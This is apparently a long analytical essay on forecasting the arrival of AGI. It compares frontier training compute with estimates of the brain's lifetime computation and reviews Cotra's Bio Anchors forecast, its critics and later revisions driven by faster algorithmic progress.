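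Claude Mythos's training compute is the hardest to estimate. Earlier in 2026, outsiders guessed around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the brain figure, based on chips and prices. In early December, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*.

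Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of undisclosed training runs, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that "most" allows for Mythos to be an exception. Nesov used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos, and guessed that Anthropic's next, larger model would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has put off training that model until January 2027. It is therefore uncertain whether any finished run has reached 10^27 FLOP.

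McCandlish's statement also makes training compute look less important. If some of the frontier models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, although they are far more capable. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 125 over the same three years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms account for most of the recent gains, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A forecast that counts only the final training run misses most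 of that compute.

### How the date moves with the brain estimate

Cannell's total assumes that matching the brain takes 10^16 FLOP per second. The most thorough attempt to estimate that speed is *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked what speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task a person can, given the right software, rather than what the minimum speed would be. He compares this to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks a new one needs. The old bridge may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but somebody could still build one with far fewer.

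The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning as well, though models of how the brain learns vary widely. Chemical signals and other slower mechanisms may matter to thought, but Carlsmith doubts they would add much to the total.

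Another method takes a part of the brain that computers can imitate and scales it up, as Moravec did with the retina. Moravec estimated that the retina's edge and motion detection takes 10^9 calculations per second, which scales to 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the signals of real retinal cells need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, which scales to 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith took this as evidence that the first method's range is too low, but considered it weak because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

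Carlsmith also considered the ceiling set by the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, and, more briefly, the rate at which parts of the brain communicate. Overall, Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

Later work has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10^16 and a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question has no canonical answer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2008 roadmap whose estimates ran from 10^15 to 10^30, but the upper end is for simulating the brain's biology in fine detail, which AGI may not need.

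*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives the highest recent figures, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second by one method and 6.2 × 10^18 by another. The first method assumes that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, it would give roughly 10^13 to 10^15, so it is poor evidence that the brain needs more computation.

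Multiplying each speed by 10^9 seconds gives a lifetime total, and the crossing date is when the largest training run first exceeds that total. The dates after 2025 assume that the largest run's compute has grown 5× a year since Grok 4 and will keep growing at that rate.

| Brain speed (FLOP per second) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | When the largest run passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | By 2019 |
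| 10^15 | 10^24 | Between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | GPT-4 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | By February 2025 (Grok 3) |
| 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^27 | Around spring 2026 |
| 6.2 × 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^27 | Early 2027 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | Spring 2030 |

Training runs have thus passed every lifetime total in Carlsmith's main range. If AGI is absent because the brain computes faster than Cannell thought, the brain must perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, and few of these estimates are that high.

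### Whether the threshold applies to today's networks

A threshold taken from the brain may be right only for a system that learns as the brain does. Steven Byrnes (2021) develops this argument in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, responding to Cotra, whose report used the brain's lifetime computation as one of several possible thresholds. Byrnes assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a particular learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that nobody understands it yet but somebody eventually will.

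On these premises, GPT-4's training reached the brain's estimated lifetime computation but used a different algorithm, so it did not test the lifetime threshold. Cotra had argued that if so little compute were enough, some well-funded company would probably have built transformative AI already. Byrnes answers that no company could run the required algorithm because nobody has discovered it.

Byrnes and Cotra also disagree about how to convert the brain's total into a requirement for computers. Cotra began with 10^24 FLOP and multiplied it by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than biology and partly because neural networks need so much data. This gives about 10^27 FLOP, which the largest runs may not have reached yet. Byrnes objects that Carlsmith's figure is already in computer operations, so a further penalty for human inefficiency counts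 the same thing twice. Byrnes would expect a factor well below one, because simulating neurons may be a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm they implement, just as simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor is a very slow way to multiply two numbers on a laptop. For example, some circuits of neurons produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer can replace one of these with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

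If AGI still requires a discovery, as this defence of the threshold implies, the growth of training runs can't be used to predict when it will arrive, and the formula that turns a threshold into a date fails even if the threshold is correct. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning at least a 25% chance, that industrial-scale training of such systems would follow within ten years of the discovery, and that a run would cost less than $10 million. In that case AGI could arrive abruptly, and forecasts that assume it needs much larger runs would predict too late a date.

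Cannell, who thinks brains and artificial networks already learn in broadly similar ways, would reject the second premise. The similarity between CLIP and the monkey's visual cortex supports this view, but the amount of data that language models need supports Byrnes.

### How much people and models learn from

If two systems ran similar learning algorithms, they ought to need similar amounts of experience to become equally capable, but language models need far more text than people do. Llama 3.1 405B's parameter count and training compute imply that it was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or some 12 trillion words. Warstadt and colleagues (2023) estimate that a person encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13, so Llama was trained on more than 100,000 times as much. Newer models were probably trained on even more. Nesov's guesses about Anthropic's Opus 4 models imply about 27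 trillion tokens.

Counting all sensory input reverses the comparison. In Cannell's table, a person takes in about 2,000 times as many bits as GPT-3, because eyes deliver far more data than text. But people who have been blind from birth learn to speak and reason as well as anyone, so most of those bits can't be essential to intelligence. Some of a language model's extra reading also goes into learning dozens of languages and much of law and medicine, which no person could do in 30 years.

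People and models also divide their computation differently. If a person keeps encountering words at the 13-year-old's rate until age 30, a brain that performs 10^25 operations uses about 4 × 10^16 of them per word, though some go into seeing and moving. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3 × 10^12 per word, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Models matched the brain's total computation without learning the way it does, and developers had little reason to make them learn that way while they could get more text.

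Recent research suggests that extra compute can partly make up for scarce data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and studied how well a model could do with unlimited compute. Repeating the text too many times made the models worse, because they began to memorise it. Much stronger penalties on large parameter values limited this problem, and combining the predictions of several separately trained models improved results further. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, the best recipe would match the ordinary method trained on about five times as much data. A fivefold gain would still leave nearly all of the 100,000-fold gap.

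None of this rules out AGI from today's methods, since a developer with enough text doesn't need a model that learns from as little of it as a child does. The gap should matter most where examples are scarce, such as in a job nobody has documented or a project that takes a year to succeed or fail. Models have made their biggest advances where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers, and the gap should matter least there.

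### What the largest models can do in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it made at least some progress on about one in eleven. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes some of the results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that improving even slightly on the standard approximation is intractable for many optimisation problems.

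Later that month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input. Experts had worked on these questions for years, so the systems outperform the best people at this kind of work.

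AI systems don't yet run a research organisation by themselves. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. The 88% covers everything from brief direction to writing half the code, so it shows how rarely the systems work alone but is little evidence of how skilled they are. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report.

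Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. That would explain why a model can settle a famous conjecture but still need supervision on ordinary software. A model can practise on millions of formal proof problems and learn from every result because a program can check each proof, but nobody can automatically score whether a company chose the right product to build.

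General test scores have risen too. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November, 24 points above GPT-5 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But these results don't cleanly measure what a given amount of training compute can do. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models for the mathematics, and have not published how much compute they used to train them or to run the long searches for proofs.

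### Already here, delayed, or further off

One could argue from this record that AGI has arrived in substance. A system that does original mathematics, writes most of a company's code and answers questions in every academic field would have met many people's idea of AGI in 2022. It arguably comes close to the standard in OpenAI's charter, at least if one leaves out physical work and counts tasks rather than whole jobs. It clearly falls short of the stricter standard of matching the best professionals, because it does worse than they do on open-ended tasks.

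Alternatively, there may already be enough compute, but the software may not be ready. Cannell expected some delay like this. If Epoch AI's 33 models had been independent attempts, the chance of all of them failing would have been 18% if each had a 5% chance of success, and 72% if each had a 1% chance. They were not independent, and some only generate video, so the list is weaker evidence against Cannell than its length suggests. Kaplan's account, which attributes most of the progress to better algorithms, also fits with a software delay.

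The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has recently moved towards a short delay. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and changed his view in large part because of the speed of progress in mathematics. If Patel is right, AGI will arrive within Cannell's window even though the compute came years before it. Cannell's errors about the growth of compute and how quickly software would follow would have cancelled out.

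The threshold could also be much too low. In 2023 Matthew Barnett gave a central estimate of 10^32 FLOP for training transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly accelerate economic growth, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Barnett calculated how much compute it would take to train a system to imitate people, treated the result as an upper bound and adjusted it downwards. A critic replied that imitation is an inefficient way to train a powerful system, and favoured a figure about four orders of magnitude above GPT-4's training compute, or roughly 10^29 FLOP. If training runs keep growing 5× a year, they would reach even 10^32 FLOP in early 2033.

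Other forecasters expect a longer wait than Patel, with or without a compute threshold. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The institute polled them in April and May, before the October results in mathematics, so some may since have moved closer to Patel. The question was also demanding, because a single occupation in which AI lags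 would delay the date.

### An illustrative update

A small calculation can illustrate how strongly the crossing should count against a brain-based threshold, though the starting probabilities and one of the spreads are arbitrary. View A, which is close to Cannell's position, centres the threshold on 10^25 FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. View B is Barnett's distribution, centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Suppose someone gives each view a 50% chance and then learns that a run of 10^27 FLOP has not produced AGI.

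If μ is the centre of a view and σ its spread, both in orders of magnitude, the probability of no AGI at training compute *C* is

$$\Pr(\text{no AGI at } C) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10} C - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. For view A, 10^27 is two standard deviations above the centre, so there was only a 2.3% chance that AGI would still be missing. For view B the chance was 95%. With equal starting odds, the remaining probability of view A is

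$$\Pr(A \mid \text{no AGI}) = \frac{0.023}{0.023 + 0.952} \approx 0.02$$

This apparent refutation depends largely on the narrow spread. Centring view A on 10^26 with a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude, which allows for more doubt about the brain, leaves it with 21%. The result also depends on the size of the largest run, which is less certain after Anthropic's recent disclosures.

| Version of view A | Largest run without AGI | No AGI expected under A | No AGI expected under B | What A keeps |
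|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, spread 1 | 10^27 | 2.3% | 95% | 2% |
| 10^25, spread 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 7% | 97% | 7% |
| 10^25, spread 1 | 10^26 | 16% | 98% | 14% |
| 10^26, spread 1.5 | 10^27 | 25% | 95% | 21% |

Barnett's threshold is based on 2023 algorithms, so a 2026 run should count for more than its raw compute. Adjusting for this makes little difference. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since mid-2023, the chance of no AGI would fall from 95% to 87% under view B and would still be below 3% under the first version of view A.

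A software delay makes much more difference. The calculation assumes that AGI appears as soon as a run is large enough, whereas Cannell thought only that it would become possible. Suppose there was a 50% chance that, even with enough compute, nobody would have found the right methods by now. View A would then have given a 51% chance of no AGI at 10^27 FLOP, and it would keep a probability of 35%. Someone who believes in a long enough delay hardly needs to change their mind, but they also can't use compute to predict a date.

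All of these numbers apply only if AGI does not yet exist. If present systems count as AGI, the probability of view A rises from 50% to 95%, because the chance of having AGI by 10^27 FLOP was 98% under view A and less than 5% under view B. The probability of the wider version of view A rises to 94%. For someone who thinks present systems are equally likely to qualify or not, the probability of view A is the average of 95% (if they do) and 2% (if they don't), or about 49%, close to the original 50%.

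## The Bio Anchors forecast of 2020 and why it came out late

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast gave most of its probability to AGI requiring 10^31 FLOP or more, which no training run has come near. Runs that exceed the brain's lifetime computation without producing AGI are therefore only weak evidence against the forecast. Many people who follow AI now think its median date, around 2050, is too late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed.

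Cotra defined transformative AI as a model that could raise the world economy's growth rate from roughly 3% a year to 30%. The forecast date is the year when somebody could afford to train such a model, though building it might take longer.

### Six thresholds

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using only the algorithms of 2020. The report gives six estimates, each a wide probability distribution.

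Three of the answers assume a neural network that runs at roughly the brain's speed. Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain and multiplied by ten to allow for the weaker designs of 2020. Going by existing networks, a model that fast would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training compute is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where *F* is the FLOP the model performs per second of its own experience, *P* is the number of parameters and *KP^α* is the number of data points it needs, with *K* about 1,700 and α about 0.8. *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience in each data point. With a horizon of one year, the formula gives 2 × 10^38 FLOP, close to the report's median of 10^38. The match is looser for shorter horizons, because Cotra drew every input from a distribution instead of multiplying central values.

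The genome threshold keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of years but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes, not all possible brains, and researchers might do the same. The evolution threshold adds up the computation in every animal's nervous system since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each about as simple as a nematode worm and performing 10^4 FLOP per second, over 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 FLOP.

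The lifetime distribution initially had a median of 10^27 FLOP. Because no company had built transformative AI, Cotra then reduced the probability of requirements that companies could already afford. She assigned zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the training compute of DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and made progressively smaller reductions up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the distribution and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

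| Threshold | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
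| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – | – |

Cotra treated the last case as meaning no transformative AI this century. Some retellings give different weights. For example, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, swaps two of the report's weights, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

### The training horizon

The horizon is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better. This is almost immediate when the task is to predict the next word, but it might take years when the task is to run a company, and each data point would then need proportionally more computation. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, the medium ones up to about 12 days, and the long ones up to 32 years. The length of the horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty.

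The argument for long horizons starts from how much more experience machines need than people to learn a skill. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a professional trains for a few years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning rule by hand, so she thought they would have to train a model to learn well, much as evolution produced animals that learn well. Natural selection depends on how an animal fares over its lifetime, so the natural first guess for the horizon was months or years.

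But Cotra also listed ways around this. People can reward an action because they expect it to help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to reach the same decision directly. And a model may need very few long examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 system had a horizon of about two minutes in games that last about 20, but it beat people because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

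The average horizon then depends on the mix of task lengths in the training data. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knew which share was realistic, and moving from 80% to 20% raises the estimated training compute by a factor of about 150,000.

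Cannell objected that the horizon was an arbitrary constant, and that the same method would have predicted AI at the level of bees or ravens around 2030, though Cannell thought AI had roughly reached that level by 2022. By Cotra's numbers, a mouse-level network with 10^12 parameters that performs 10^12 FLOP per second would need about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train with a one-second horizon and 2 × 10^29 with the medium one. The second figure is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, so if AI had matched a mouse by 2022, the medium horizon was much too long.

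One reader answered that AI had not matched those animals, but found Cannell's example of primate-level vision hard to dismiss. I think vision is the wrong test, because a model that labels images gets its feedback immediately and nobody proposed a long horizon for it. Cotra wanted long horizons for learning new skills efficiently, which the systems of 2022 did worst. Cotra had also run a check of this kind and concluded that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong. As with Cannell's cat, the result depends on how one rates the animal's abilities.

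Later evidence seems to favour short horizons, although Scott Alexander considered the short-horizon threshold ruled out in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), because METR's measurements show that models can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR's time horizon is the length of a task that a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is the length of the experience it learns from. If a model that learned mostly by predicting words can do a day's work, short training has carried over to long tasks, which is the assumption behind the short-horizon threshold. The absence of AGI doesn't count against the threshold either, because training runs have not reached 10^31 FLOP, or even the lower figure that better algorithms would now imply.

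### From thresholds to a date

Cotra estimated when the thresholds would be reached by projecting how much compute a developer could buy. In the report's spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

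This part of the forecast has been accurate so far. It puts the largest training run of 2025 at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. In an earlier projection, Epoch AI expected only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 was above the top of the projection's range.

Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the requirement, at the speeds and up to the limits in the table. For the medium-horizon threshold, the requirement falls 1,000-fold by 2040, from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, and then stops falling. Affordable compute grows about 1.9× a year and reaches that level around 2044. The overall forecast combines all six thresholds, using their weights and the 10% for none of them. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, reports it as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

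Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive set of inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the resulting chances of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% and 45%, with 18% for the best guess. The model's forecast for the next 15 years therefore varied widely across inputs that Cotra considered defensible.

### What the growth rates turned out to be

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors that added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the research, which produces better AI. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected the move from 20% to all to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The new model moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

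John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data in 2025, and Alexander applied the results to Cotra as well. According to Alexander, both had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, but it grew about 10.7×. They were close on spending and on the price of compute. They left out growth in the length of training runs, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.4× a year. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3× a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 3×.

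The difference is easiest to see on a gap of 10 orders of magnitude, which happens to be the distance between the short-horizon and evolution thresholds:

$$\frac{10}{\log_{10} 3.6} = 18.0\ \text{years} \qquad\qquad \frac{10}{\log_{10} 10.7} = 9.7\ \text{years}$$

The next table applies both rates to Cotra's thresholds. It starts from Grok 4's training compute in July 2025, lowers each requirement by 1.3× or 3× a year from July 2020, and ignores all limits on spending and algorithms.

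| Threshold | Year reached at 3.6× | Year reached at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2026 | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 2032 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2036 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2038 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2044 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2050 | 2037 |

If growth could continue at the faster rate, even the computation of all animal evolution would be within reach by 2037. Switching from the medium to the long horizon raises the compute requirement by a factor of more than 3,000 but adds only a little over three years. Alexander likewise found that using only the medium-horizon threshold barely changes the model's estimates. The thresholds, which critics attacked as strange, therefore had relatively little effect on the forecast.

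The figure of 3.6× probably overstates the growth the forecast assumed. Cotra's spreadsheet implies only about 2.5× a year once algorithms are included, and Crox compared an expected 2.5× with an observed 12×. At 2.5× a year, growth of 10 orders of magnitude takes 25 years. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the shortfall on Alexander's numbers but only a little over half on Crox's. Faster growth in physical compute explains the rest.

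Cotra had warned that this input had received less research than any other major part of the model. Its main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which found that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they can with a benchmark. That adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error in the rate. The rest comes from the difference between image recognition and frontier language models. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving every 8 months in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Cotra's halving time of two years for the medium horizon falls just outside that interval.

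The limits on algorithmic improvement also contributed to the late date, though Alexander attributes it to one wrong rate. With a rate of 3× a year and the 1,000-fold limit left in place, the medium-horizon requirement would have stopped falling in 2026 instead of 2040, and the forecast date would still have been about 2044. Without the limit, the date would have been late 2032. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, algorithms have already improved by more than the 1,000-fold that Cotra allowed for this threshold by 2100.

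### How Crox reached 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, but omits that Crox also lowered the model's requirement for AGI. Faster growth alone moved the date from about 2040, Crox's starting point for the model, to late 2034. Crox then cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, measured against the algorithms of 2022, and the two changes together gave late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average over scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035.

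Crox based the lower requirement on the AI systems of late 2024, not on the brain. Crox judged that these systems could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had assumed a gap of six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so a little over five remained from 2.5%. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% possible. In the most conservative scenario, with 1% and a wider gap, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP.

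AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute required for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers. Both models keep Cotra's basic calculation, in which effective compute grows until it meets a requirement, but they estimate that requirement from what current AI can do.

### The critics and the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that brains and machines use computation so differently that we can infer little about what one needs from what the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods long before 2050, which would make the calculation irrelevant. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would still publish a biologically inspired estimate that AGI was 30 years away.

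Alexander finds that no such change of method has occurred, because the scaling laws have mostly held and he considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a break to count. That judgment depends on the threshold, and reasoning models did improve along a dimension that Cotra's model left out. Yudkowsky was still right about the direction, since the case for a date before 2050 needed only a new method or an early payoff from the existing one. The objection to using brains has also held up, as the model's successors no longer rely on them. The prediction about 30-year estimates was wrong, because the dates in forecasts descended from Bio Anchors are now only a few years away.

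The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its detail, was little more than an assumption that Moore's Law would continue. Moore's Law was the wrong input to single out, because compute per dollar has recently improved by about 1.5× a year, which explains roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute. Most of the rest came from higher spending and longer training runs. But nostalgebraist was right more broadly that one or two inputs determine the model's answer, and also noticed in passing how thin the evidence was for its forecast of algorithmic progress.

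Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that Cotra's forecast was too confident because it used a distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. For example, if the gap is 10 orders of magnitude and growth rates of 3.6× and 10.7× a year are equally likely, there is a 50% chance of arrival within ten years. Using a single intermediate rate of 6.2× gives 12.6 years and no chance of arrival within ten. Hobbhahn's correction would have made an early date look less surprising, but it would not have moved the median much unless the central rate also changed. With two more years of data, he also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, and his median forecast for transformative AI was 2036.

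Matthew Barnett thought that biological comparisons left the threshold too uncertain, but his own estimate from imitation, 10^32 FLOP, was hardly more certain. Its standard deviation of three orders of magnitude matters less than it seems to, because it corresponds to 2.9 years of growth at 10.7× a year, compared with 7.5 years at 2.5×. If algorithms improved 3× a year, Cotra's medium-horizon threshold was about 10^33 FLOP by 2023, and Crox's requirement was about 7 × 10^31. The three estimates are surprisingly close, within a factor of about 16, but their errors are so wide that the agreement could easily be luck.

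### Cotra's revisions

Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 only two years after the report. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence that short-horizon training could be enough, and surprisingly fast recent progress.

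Later still, Cotra gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 for a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI. The 2020 model had given transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and a 9 to 11% chance by 2031 or 2032. Because the weaker milestone is easier to reach, the roughly fivefold increase overstates how far Cotra's view had moved.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the 2022 update lists about five changes and that none of them is simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This counts against the claim that a single input made the forecast late. Cotra reached an earlier date by changing the definition and the horizon, and Crox did so by changing growth rates and the observed level of automation. If several different corrections all lead to an earlier date, we can't tell from the date alone which of them was right.

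### Whether 2030 is a confirmation

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he found more plausible, around the time it came out, and getting a median of about 2030. One critic replied that if the method can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, forecasters must start with an intuition and then choose inputs to match it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuition, but agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

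The recollection helps the method a little, because it suggests that the same equations could have given 2030 before most of the evidence arrived. But it also shows how freely a user could choose the answer. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky makes a more modest case for the approach. He accepted most of the specific criticisms and still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. The late limit has held up reasonably well, since at recent growth rates training compute would pass even the evolution threshold well before 2050. The method did worse at ruling out early dates, as Cotra's best guess gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast in Alexander's circle.

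Alexander notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes", which is weak support. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so there is no outcome to compare the date with, and the people whose opinions it matches have seen the same data that went into the correction. Opinion is also less uniform than this suggests, since the experts and superforecasters polled in spring 2026 still expected their own demanding milestone around mid-century. The record supports Cotra's bet that spending, prices and algorithmic efficiency would change steadily enough to measure. It is much weaker evidence that AGI arrives when their product reaches a particular number.

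Crox's scenarios are a better test because they give a level of automation for each year. In the aggressive scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026. That won't happen, because people still steer or contribute to most of the code changes at Google DeepMind. In the central scenario, AI can automate half of AI research by the end of 2027 and all of it a year later.

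## Can algorithmic progress be counted as extra compute?

Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from Cotra's 1.3× a year to Epoch AI's 3× accounts for much of the difference between a forecast of 2050 and one of 2030. But published estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. They measure different things, not all of which multiply compute in the way a forecast requires.

### Where the figure of 3× comes from

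In 2024, Ho and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on a few standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law in which a model's prediction error *L* depends on its number of parameters *N* and its amount of training data *D*, and they let both become more effective every year:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{nt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{dt})^{\beta}}$$

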